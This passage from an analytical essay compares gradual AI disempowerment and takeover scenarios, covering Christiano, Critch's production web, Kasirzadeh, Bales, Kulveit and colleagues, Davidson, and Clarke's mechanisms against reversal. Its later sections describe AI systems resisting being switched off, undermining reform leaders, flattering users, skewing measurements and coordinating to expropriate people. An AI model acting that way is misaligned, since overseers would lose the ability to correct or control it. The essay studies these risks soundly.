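Shulman went further and doubted that intermediate outcomes could last. If people still have fairly well aligned AI, he expected them to use it immediately to build better aligned AI and reverse most of the damage, including harms like Facebook's click-maximising manipulation. If they have lost the power to reverse the damage, he expected the decline to continue to a near-total loss of control. Another commenter agreed that the world would end up at one of these extremes but noted that somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked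 to solve alignment, so people would need solutions they could check.

Shulman's argument depends on whether the power to reverse things is all or nothing. It might not be if some groups of people have it and others don't, a possibility Shulman allowed for. He imagined AI systems, including robot armies, taking over the United States and China while Japan's systems remained under human control. If neither side could conquer the other, the world would stay divided between human-run and AI-run states. This outcome could be partial in both control and long-run value, but only because the states were closely matched in power. Slowness would help only if it gave some states time to solve alignment before their own systems took over.

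Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a patchwork could arise without any takeover. Groups of people colonise the universe with the help of their AIs, and each group builds its own idea of utopia, and some of these are terrible. Christiano considered this a separate problem from intent alignment, since the AIs do roughly what their users ask.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is much more explicit about the ending. It contains several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single human or machine agent is the cause.

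In the best known slow scenario, companies automate one task after another, and their AI systems pursue a crude goal such as maximising production. Some of the companies supply what the others need, such as building sites, 3D printers and electricity. Together they become a "production web" that can run without input from outside companies. The web keeps growing and uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until people can't survive.

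Critch calls the cause a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of which agents carry it out. Here the process is competitive pressure to produce. If people reform one company, others still face the same pressure and can take its place. This makes the decline persistent, and extinction then makes the loss permanent, so there is no need to explain separately why people never recover.

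One commenter asked when companies in the production web would start using their resources against their shareholders' interests, since a company whose AI was loyal to its shareholders could also automate fully, trade with the other companies and produce at nearly maximum efficiency. If loyal companies can keep up, their owners should be able to buy water and clean air with their share of the output. For everyone to die, loyal companies would have to lose the competition, or owners would have to lose control of companies that they still own on paper. The second happens to the investors in Christiano's Part I. The production web is total on every measure if it runs to the end, but whether it does depends on whether ownership still gives people any power.

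Critch also describes a fast version, the "flash economy". Several AI systems become superintelligent over a few months and agree to divide up the Earth and the space above it. In the first year, a large part of humanity gets free housing and food. By the second year, people depend completely on the machine economy, which defends its factories too well for anyone to stop it. The same depletion of resources then kills everyone. The slower version also ends in extinction, but it leaves more time for alignment research or better regulation to prevent that.

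### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Human extinction in Critch's stories results from an economy that runs well without people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is concerned instead with the collapse of society, and contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh disputes how existential catastrophe is usually defined, as well as how it is expected to happen. Toby Ord, for example, describes it as a single decisive event and explicitly leaves out combinations of events that are bad in sum.

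Her causal account borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another:

1. Many different AI systems cause local harms, none of which threatens humanity.
2. The harms spread along particular connections between the economy, politics and the military. A superintelligence, by contrast, would reach everything at once.
3. Harms from different sources meet and amplify each other. Governments increase surveillance, for example, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.
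4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability.
5. Past a critical threshold, even a modest shock sets off failures that cascade from one system to the next.

Kasirzadeh draws the path as a zigzag with local recoveries, so an improvement lasting several years would be compatible with her hypothesis. She gives no timescale and leaves others to locate the thresholds. Without a threshold, people can't tell from a long list of AI harms whether they are near a collapse.

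She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and finance.

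Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at the same time. Billions of people lose electricity and financial markets collapse. Riots follow, and attempts to restore order fail because years of disinformation have destroyed trust. Errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

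Harms build up visibly in this story before a sudden end, but it illustrates the hypothesis less well than it first appears to. Under the hypothesis, a modest trigger can be enough because society has become so fragile. The trigger in this scenario is an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To judge how much the accumulated harms contributed, a reader would have to imagine the same attack on a society with high trust and stable markets, or a much smaller attack on the society of 2040.

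The ending is also less certain than the definition suggests. Kasirzadeh defines the accumulative hypothesis by an "unrecoverable" collapse, but at the end of the scenario she says that recovery is extremely hard and that irreversible collapse is a real possibility. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanent ruin, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but it doesn't explain why survivors could not rebuild, and the pandemic was a global shock that didn't end in collapse. Her scenario supports slow onset and very high severity but leaves permanence largely open. She also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophic risk that falls short of existential risk,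 which fits the scenario better.

### The polycrisis model

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), which complements Kasirzadeh's paper, presents a similar model that leads to more than one ending. Unlike typical sudden-takeover scenarios, it assumes that many people and institutions hold power at the outset, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. Bales argues that AI could cause several harms, that these would make one another much worse, and that the combined harm could amount to an existential catastrophe.

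These harms interact mainly by reducing society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Constant emergencies could exhaust institutions, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people who can protect themselves have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is happening.

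Bales describes three ways this could end. A few people, companies or states might gain extreme power. Competition might lead people to hand most decisions to AI systems, so that nobody is in charge. Or AI systems might take over, which would be easier in a divided society that had already given them much of the power. As Bales notes, the first two count as existential catastrophes only if they last. A takeover would also fit his model, although it might happen quickly after years of slow decline. He claims only that these paths are plausible enough to deserve study.

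### The 2021 survey of experts

Part I was not a fringe idea among specialists. In 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed leading researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. These were the average answers:

| Scenario | Mean share |
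|---|---|
| Christiano's Part I | 18% |
| Christiano's Part II | 16% |
| A superintelligence takes over | 16% |
| War or misuse of AI | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. On average, respondents gave Christiano's two stories together about twice as much probability as the sudden superintelligence, although some of the answers under "other" were variations on these three scenarios. The respondents had all chosen to work on AI risk, and they were judging stories with few concrete details.

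The survey asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, so its results exclude slow declines that stop short of one. Suppose the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe is 10%. An 18% share for Part I then means a 1.8% chance that a decline like Part I happens *and* ends in existential catastrophe. If the overall chance of such a decline is 2%, nine in ten would end that way, but if it is 36%, only one in twenty would. The survey is consistent with both. Its results show that many specialists thought a slow decline *could* be existential, but they can't be used to estimate how often one would stop earlier.

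### Endings compared

The table separates what each author says about the pace of the catastrophe from what they say about its final state. The last column gives the author's reason for thinking that state is permanent, whether or not the reason is convincing. The table includes a row for Kulveit and colleagues, though their argument needs a longer treatment.

| Scenario | Onset | Visibility | Final state | Stated reason for permanence |
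|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Part I | Gradual, but perhaps only a few years in all | People sense a problem and disagree about what it is | People can't steer society, and their values are a weak force | AI-driven manipulation outcompetes human reasoning, and AI systems oppose reform |
| Christiano, Part II | Long build-up, then a rapid cascade | Small failures are visible, but their scale is unclear | AI systems have control, probably after great destruction | People can't remove the influence-seeking systems |
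| Christiano, Part II without violence | Gradual automation of the state | Hidden until institutions ignore an order | Leaders keep their titles and have no power | Any response depends on the same institutions |
| Critch, production web | Step-by-step automation | People can see companies automating, and may welcome the output | Extinction | Nobody is left to recover |
| Kasirzadeh | Slow loss of resilience, then sudden collapse | Visible as many separate social problems | Global collapse, possibly irreversible | Critical systems are interconnected and fail together |
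| Bales | Harms build up over years | Harms are visible, but people struggle to agree on them | Extreme concentration of power, loss of human control, or AI takeover | Those with power keep it, or competition stops anyone from withdrawing |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Incremental loss of influence | Partly visible, and easy to mistake for progress | Permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction | Institutions no longer need people, who lose their leverage over them |

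## Ask whether lost influence leads on to total loss

People steer governments, markets and cultures partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also have a less obvious influence, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. A king who wants an army has to feed his soldiers, and a company that wants skilled staff has to pay wages they will accept. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Once machines do the work and the thinking, institutions gain little by keeping people healthy, educated or content.

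None of this requires an AI system that seeks power or deceives anyone. In Wiblin's summary of the argument, people lose control even if every AI does exactly what it is told. Competing companies, ministries and media businesses give the orders, and those that insist on slower human judgement fall behind.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, employers replace workers, and later managers and investors, with cheaper and more capable AI systems. People lose their wages, and with them most of the spending that influences what companies produce. Companies then produce for the remaining buyers, which may be other companies run by AI.

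In culture, AI systems write the stories, compose the music and keep lonely people company, so more and more ideas come from them. Until now, a way of life that stopped people from working or feeding themselves tended to die out with its followers. Once nobody needs human labour, a culture could be bad for people and still spread. The researcher Tom Davidson, who rejects much of the argument, accepts this as a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025.

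The state has needed its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If AI fills those roles, a government can ignore a strike or a protest with few consequences. Officials may also ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls the result a "techno-bureaucratic state", which governs effectively but has no mechanisms for democratic participation.

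Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could worsen faults these systems already have. Where a market rewards addictive products, for example, AI will find more addictive ones. Losses in one system can also cause losses in the others. Owners of AI companies can pay for media and lobbying. Voters who trust AI more than people may elect politicians who hand it more decisions, and those politicians may remove rules that had slowed automation.

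*Memetic Capture* (2026) says this cycle starts in culture, where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. The paper offers social media as proof that AI can already radicalise politics and shift elections, but the evidence is mixed. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that a chronological feed barely changed the political attitudes of Facebook and Instagram users over three months around the 2020 American election. An experiment on individual users could still miss effects on a whole society.

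One of the paper's co-authors thought that economic and cultural changes could easily reinforce each other at people's expense. Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't instead keep one another working well, since they start out that way. Both are possible because mutual reinforcement strengthens whatever trend already exists, so the argument needs a steady pressure against human influence. Competition supplies that pressure as long as AI keeps getting better and cheaper, but *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises the gradual accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), think that workers' share of income could even rise if progress stalled while some essential jobs still needed people. In that case, the decline in human influence might stop before any of the remedies below were needed.

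### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome for each system.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may be richer than today, but they own a small and shrinking share and can't influence what the economy is for | People can't afford food, housing or energy, although total output is still growing |
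| Culture | People have plenty to read, watch and discuss, but AI produces nearly all of it and human ideas rarely spread | The dominant culture works against people's basic interests, and they can no longer resist or reshape it |
| State | Citizens live in safety under laws that they had little part in making and may not understand | Citizens can't protect their freedoms, their property or their lives |

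They count even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of humanity's potential, although it need not cost any lives or welfare.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a similar outcome. It expresses human agency as a number between 0 and 1 and acknowledges that the number doesn't show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.3 could mean that everyone has a little influence, or that a few hundred people have a great deal and everyone else has none.

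That difference is behind much of the disagreement. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. He can imagine everyone losing power even after researchers solve alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit answered that if "aligned" means roughly doing what the developer wants, the convincing versions require neither misaligned AI nor a small group holding power. The two outcomes might feel similar to most people, since in both they would live at someone else's discretion.

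### How comfort could turn into destitution

A population can lose influence and stay comfortable as long as it can pay for what it needs. That could change, as Duvenaud expects, once a growing machine economy competes with people for land and energy.

A simple condition shows how this could hurt people who were doing well. Let *h* be people's share of world income, *r* the share of world income that pays for land and other natural resources, and *n* the fraction of those resources that people need to stay alive. People can afford to live only if

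h ≥ n × r

Trammell and Patel put *r*, the share of world income that goes to natural resources, at about 5% today. If people needed a fifth of all natural resources to survive, they could pay for them with 1% of world income. Trammell and Patel expect *r* to stay low, perhaps for a long time, but presumably to approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. The same resources would then cost about 20% of world income. A population whose share of income had fallen to 5% and stayed there could live in luxury for decades and then be unable to buy food.

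The condition also implies that people might escape if *n* fell. Better farming would lower it, and so would moving industry into space, because the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. An economy that collected most of that light would give up very little by leaving people the whole planet. The dangerous period would come after machines had filled the Earth but before they had built much elsewhere. Critch's production web scenario ends in that period, with the web using up the water and oxygen that people depend on.

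States might do less to help people than they would today. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI with rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue rather than their citizens' work, and so have less reason to look after those citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That may be arguable for Venezuela, but Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on public jobs, subsidies and health care for their citizens while giving them little political power. These two countries are better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

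One commenter on Davidson's notes thought that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their population because they needed people's work. That need doesn't always protect people, since the Khmer Rouge depended on farm workers and still caused the deaths of around a fifth of Cambodians or more. On the other hand, rich democracies support millions of pensioners who no longer work. But pensioners have votes and working relatives, and it's unclear how much either would protect them in a country where nobody's work mattered.

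Most proposals for protecting people would make them depend more on the state. Kulveit pointed out that property and welfare payments both rely on the state to enforce them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since people already need the state to protect their property. Another commenter, answering for Kulveit, said that people robbed of their savings today can still earn a wage, but without wages everyone would be like a pensioner, who may starve if the pension stops.

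### Capital ownership and property law

Davidson is optimistic mainly because people would lose their wages but keep their property. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax anything above that. The human owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because AI advisers could invest for them.

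An economic mechanism supports the first part of this. While production needs both people and machines, extra machines soon become less useful, much as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. Owners who accumulate machines therefore drive down their own returns and raise wages. Trammell and Patel argue that this correction fails once robots can do everything that workers do, because new robots then stay useful however many there are, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100%. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is also fairly hopeful about existing institutions, arguing that economics, law and political science make bad long-run futures look less likely, although liberal institutions would have to change, perhaps radically, to include AIs.

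Even if property rights hold, they protect only people who own something. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is now 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise it to 0.95 or more. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

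Ownership could also pass from humans to AI systems. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything will eventually belong to those who start out rich, save the most and invest for the longest term. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz points out that they apply this to charitable trusts but not to AI systems. An AI that could own property and had instructions to maximise its returns would save more patiently than any family. If its capital grew by 22% a year and people's by 20%, the ratio of human to AI wealth would halve about every 42 years, even as people became immensely rich.

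Davidson's point about subsistence wages is meant to rule this out, but a commenter objected that the same reasoning would show that companies can never grow, because competition pushes their revenue down to their costs. But some companies do earn more than their costs, reinvest the profit and gain a lasting advantage of scale. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence level, though he expected them to come close. He also found it plausible that AI systems could disguise their consumption as business spending, which would be hard to tax.

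People's claims also depend on who would enforce them. Richard Ngo, in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (LessWrong, March 2026), argues that economic reasoning takes property rights for granted, although they rest on a legal system's commitment to punish theft even when punishment costs more than the crime did. He thinks economists mostly ask what is worth doing at the margin, whereas political power depends on who would win in the worst case. He defines autonomy as being able to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. By that definition, a person who owns a thousand robots but relies on AI police to keep them has a high income and very little autonomy.

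Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. A commenter replied that kings did not lose their powers quietly, since Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. If that reading is right, human owners would lose control through open conflict or the threat of it, which is closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

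The aristocracy is perhaps a better comparison, because it declined peacefully in many countries. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (January 2025), notes that landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, and lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Factories and railways gave much higher returns than farmland, so industrialists who started with far less overtook them. Millidge expects AI to create new forms of capital too, such as ownership of AI minds and computing power. Davidson's AI advisers could move people's money into these, but rules keep most small investors out of private markets. Trammell and Patel report that private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Another commenter pointed out that the same rules would shut out most AI systems, so Davidson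 thought the rules would mainly concentrate wealth among a few people.

History gives only limited support to either side. Many aristocratic families lost power but remained comfortable, as in relative disempowerment. However, the people around them, including industrialists, shared their needs, such as breathable air.

Property law also has to decide who owns machines that run by themselves. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an automated newsletter that could produce and distribute issues indefinitely, and distinguishes systems with a traceable owner from those without one. A large business with no traceable owner would generate wealth that no person controlled, even in a country that had never granted AI the right to own anything.

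### Redistribution

If a few people end up with most of the capital, governments could tax them and share out the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think this should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to reward hard work, and voters tend to consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages. Total output would also be far larger. Mowshowitz, who is much more pessimistic about who will be in charge, agrees that a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort if those in power wanted that.

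The need for such a policy could arise well before full automation. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which people can't fully insure themselves against bad luck. In the scenario where automation mainly speeds up the growth of capital, total consumption is about 18% higher and the capital stock about 63% higher than without automation. In the scenario where it mainly affects productivity, total consumption rises, but poor, low-skilled households consume less than they would without it. The model doesn't include AI systems that own property or influence governments, so it shows only that abundance alone doesn't protect poor people.

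Capital is hard to tax because investors can move it abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At an interest rate of 5%, that country has twice as much of the capital as the other after about a decade. At 100%, which very fast growth might allow, it takes a year. Sanctions on tax havens work today partly because the havens are small, but a country that attracted most of the world's robots might soon outgrow all the countries trying to punish it.

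The form of the payments also matters. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital. Both can produce the same distribution of income after tax. But a basic income keeps pace only if governments index it to capital income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby for slower growth in the payment. If the payment grew by 3% a year in an economy growing by 10%, recipients would get richer every year while their share of output halved about every ten and a half years. Few might object until land or energy became expensive.

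Davidson proposes a version of basic capital. The state would give everyone money raised from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. This is a better design than an annual grant because people would have an income without a new political decision every year, though a government could still repeal the law or seize the assets.

Lost influence might not lead to total loss if citizens kept some real power. Trammell and Patel suggest they could, because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may give ever more people the means to do great damage, and a society could perhaps arrange for them to have just enough of that power to demand a say. Kulveit objects, and Mowshowitz agrees, that people's share of useful capacity for violence will fall towards zero along with their share of capital, so their threats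 would stop working. Even if Kulveit is wrong, a society in which welfare depended on the threat of engineered viruses might end in catastrophe faster than one without welfare.

### AI delegates loyal to their users

People who can't follow a machine economy might rely on AI systems that can. Davidson expects that if researchers solve alignment, anyone who wants a truthful and very capable AI adviser will be able to have one. These advisers would warn presidents and company directors when their policies were about to make them lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so he thinks their leaders could probably agree to stop. Ordinary citizens could each have an AI that represented their political interests.

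He also thinks gradual disempowerment requires AI to stay slightly misaligned, and he doubts that this could last long. Reasonably well-aligned systems could do years of alignment research at more than a hundred times human speed and improve their successors, while badly misaligned ones would produce the more familiar kind of takeover. Shulman made a similar argument about alignment research in response to Christiano's scenario.

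One of the paper's co-authors gave a different reason for expecting it to last. Safe AI might perform worse than unsafe AI, so companies might not use a solution to alignment even if they had one, for fear of losing to competitors. Leaders might also knowingly accept the danger. Someone could choose a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and each person who did so would put pressure on the others to follow. Countries that want to cooperate also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

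Kulveit asks whom each AI would act for. If the United States government's systems serve the institution, they may keep it running while officials merely approve what the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the republic turns into a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. They might, if an adviser's warning persuaded them more than the ministry's own AI, which would be telling them that everything was working well.

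Good advice also helps only if people want it. When Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, he imagined about twenty leading AI companies whose customers preferred flattery to unwelcome truths. In his scenario, people adopted "successionism", the belief that AI may rightly replace humanity, because it justified what they were already doing. Governments couldn't agree to slow down, because neither side's AI could verify the other's without inspecting its code and training data, and no government would allow that. To compete at all, people had to use AI systems that diverted more than 99% of the value they created to their own aims and passed on the rest.

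In this story, a minority keeps truthful AI and invests carefully, but controls less than 1% of the world's wealth. Nobody has to die, and that minority may live very well. The outcome is still close to a total loss if value depends on how the rest of the universe's resources are used. Davidson found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He noted that cultures often change because older generations die, which might not happen in his scenario.

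Delegation could begin to change what people want before anyone loses a job to a fully independent AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants make their users more productive while distorting their judgement, these teams will outcompete people working alone, and more of the world's work will reflect values that the people nominally responsible for it don't hold. Davidson expects consumers to limit such damage, because people who fall for harmful content do visibly worse and lose status. Kulveit replied that culture forms consumers' preferences. He thought anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money could influence what Elon Musk believes.

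Another commenter doubted that the larger producer always wins. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could remove that shortage, so groups that funded only 1% of AI-written content might still produce enough good work to hold people's attention. This defence works only if platforms let people find such work and the public prefers it.

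### AI systems that gain wealth lawfully

All the arguments so far treat growing AI influence as something to resist. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit's forum post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. Groups have often lost relative power as economies grew, and he mentioned the aristocracy, whose decline few people now regret. If AI systems prospered by trading with people and had no reason to harm them, people might still live comfortably but no longer be the most powerful group.

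*Dos Capital* mentions a related proposal by Guive Assadi to let AI systems own property so that they have a stake in the legal system. An AI with property to lose would have a reason to defend the courts, which also protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", corporations run by AI, partly so that the law can hold someone liable for what AI agents do. It considers the objection that A-corps would accumulate wealth and so hasten gradual disempowerment, but argues that without them the gains would probably go to a few AI companies anyway. It also suggests that taxes might discourage AI systems less than people, because AI systems may not have leisure as an alternative to work. Humans would still vote and regulate AI.

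Mowshowitz thinks that AI systems would end up with all the capital in such a system even if they respected everyone's rights. They might also stop respecting those rights, because one group can be expropriated without weakening property law for everyone else. When Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290, the Crown took their houses and the debts owed to them, and other landowners' titles were no less secure. AI systems could coordinate to do the same to people. The votes that *How to Count AIs* relies on would then matter only if the police and the army still answered to elected governments.

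Lawful conduct also doesn't solve the problem of scarce resources. AI-run companies could buy farmland at the market price, one field at a time, until people couldn't afford to eat. To prevent this, the law would have to keep some resources off the market, for example by reserving enough land and energy for people and banning the sale of that reserve. That would protect a minimum standard of living, but it wouldn't give people any influence over the rest of the economy.

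A commenter on Davidson's notes doubted that even a generous ruler would keep people alive as they are now. Doing so might be cheap, but someone could always find a cheaper arrangement and call it humanity, such as uploading everyone into computers or running simulations of the best moments in human history. Davidson thought the commenter underestimated how cheap it would be to keep everyone alive, even if each person had up to eight children, although he expected stricter limits on family size to become necessary later.

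### Current readings of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human influence directly. Possible indicators include the share of income that goes to labour, the share of firms that use AI, and how many decisions people delegate to it.

The United States Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share in the nonfarm business sector at 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. A falling share is consistent with the argument, but the share was falling long before modern AI, and economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to automation, the market power of large firms, or the way statisticians count depreciation and housing. Trammell and Patel report that capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of income across developed countries, but the American figure can't be compared directly with that range because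 it covers only part of the economy.

AI adoption is more clearly rising. The share of American firms that report using AI in the Census Bureau's regular survey has grown since 2023. The survey counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu the same way as a bank that lets AI decide on loans, so it measures how widely AI has spread, not how much authority firms have given it.

On delegation, *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates on personal subjects such as relationships. With very many users, even that rate could affect many people. But the study measured the potential for harm in private conversations, and the argument depends much more on decisions in companies and ministries.

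These indicators could look the same at this stage whether a society's loss of influence is about to level off or is heading toward total loss. The price of natural resources may give better warning than any of them of the step from relative to absolute disempowerment, because people could keep a constant share of income and still become unable to live on it. Trammell and Patel see few signs so far that natural resources' share of income is rising from about 5%.

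## Test whether the loss could be undone

Whether people ever recover from a disaster matters far more to long-run value than how bad things get in the meantime. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, each worth the same. A disaster that removes 90% of the value of the next three centuries, after which people fully recover, removes 0.027% of the total. If they never recover, the loss is 90%, more than three thousand times as much. Even a permanent loss of 1% would be about 37 times as large as the temporary one. People living through the first three centuries of the 90% disaster would suffer equally whether or not humanity later recovered.

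If a catastrophe leaves survivors, it is existential only if something stops every later generation from undoing the loss. In sudden scenarios, the obstacle is usually a victorious AI that won't give power back. Slow scenarios leave people alive and in office for years while they can see the problem, so anyone who calls such a decline existential has to explain why they never reverse it.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, thought Part I of Christiano's essay was unclear about whether the loss could be undone. Part I doesn't end in extinction, so it describes an existential catastrophe only if some worse future becomes locked in. Clarke noted that such futures could vary widely. Humans might slowly die out, as some insects do today, or spend their lives in addictive virtual realities without any real freedom. They might also live better than people do now but use only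 1% of the resources they could have reached in space. If value grows in proportion to resources, the permanence of that pleasant world would make it a 99% loss.

### Clarke's five mechanisms

Clarke describes five mechanisms that could keep AI systems in place after at least some people realise that the systems are pursuing the wrong things.

Short-term competition is one obstacle to undoing the loss. A police chief may know that a cheap predictive algorithm is biased against people of colour, but dropping it would probably raise reported crime, and the chief's career depends on that number. Companies and governments face similar choices, and those that hold back lose influence to those that don't. This can happen even if competition doesn't intensify. According to a reply in the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, easily measured goals are easier to pursue,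 so the organisations that pursue them tend to outcompete the rest.

Regulatory capture is another obstacle to undoing the loss, because people who profit from the systems will lobby to keep them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the United States government in 2019, when regulators were trying to bring in new rules.

It may also be ambiguous whether anything is wrong, since the AI systems will be improving the numbers people use to judge. Even Clarke's police example is ambiguous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, wasn't sure that people would, on reflection, choose more crime with only human bias over less crime with a biased algorithm.

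Measures can become very inaccurate. New York's police used crime statistics from a system called CompStat to help decide officers' pay and promotion. Clarke reports that in one year recorded crime was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the real fall was about 40%. The discrepancy became known because officers talked about it, but if an AI system ran the measurements, there might be no such witnesses.

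The fourth mechanism is dependency. Once most of society runs on AI, switching it off could bring society close to collapse. Clarke compares this with electricity. If researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would try to modify the grid and discredit the research, but they probably wouldn't give up electricity. People who depend on AI would also lose the skills to manage without it, because a country where AI does the work of doctors and lawyers has little reason to fund medical and law schools.

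Finally, the AI systems may oppose attempts to take back influence. If a system has made people report feeling safer, switching it off would reduce those reports, so it has a reason to prevent this. How it resists depends on how general it is. A police AI that minimises only the current day's complaints might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't plan a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless. A more general AI could cut funding for research into better systems or undermine the leaders of a reform movement. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, expected companies and states to build the general kind because long-term planning brings them large economic and military gains.

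| Mechanism | Effect on reversal | What could overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term competition | Delays it | A rule that binds all the competitors |
| Regulatory capture | Delays it | Voters, or a crisis that outweighs the lobby |
| Genuine ambiguity | Delays it while the measures look good | Measurements that the AI systems can't influence |
| Dependency | Delays it, and prevents it only if society can't survive the transition | Retraining people while the old systems keep running |
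| Opposition by AI systems | Can prevent it | Outwitting or overpowering the systems, if people still can |

Clarke thinks that competition, capture and ambiguity only delay a correction, but that dependency and opposition could make the loss permanent. The claim about permanence is too strong for dependency alone, since people can relearn lost skills if they have time.

Whether an obstacle delays reversal or prevents it depends on how the chance of reversal changes over time. If people have a 5% chance of reversing the loss in any decade, they have about a 92% chance of doing so within 500 years. If the chance starts at 5% and halves every decade, there is about a 90% chance that they never will. Competition, lobbying and ambiguity can keep the chance low for a long time, but the loss becomes permanent only if something keeps lowering it.

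### Climate change, farming and New Zealand

Clarke looks for these mechanisms in three historical cases. Competition, lobbying and ambiguity all delayed a response to climate change. Power companies that gave up fossil fuels would have lost business to those that didn't. Five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying the European Union. Scientists didn't reach a consensus until the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to the warming. Some of the damage is now irreversible, but Clarke points out that the reason is physical. A delay in correcting AI systems would become permanent only if something else made it so.

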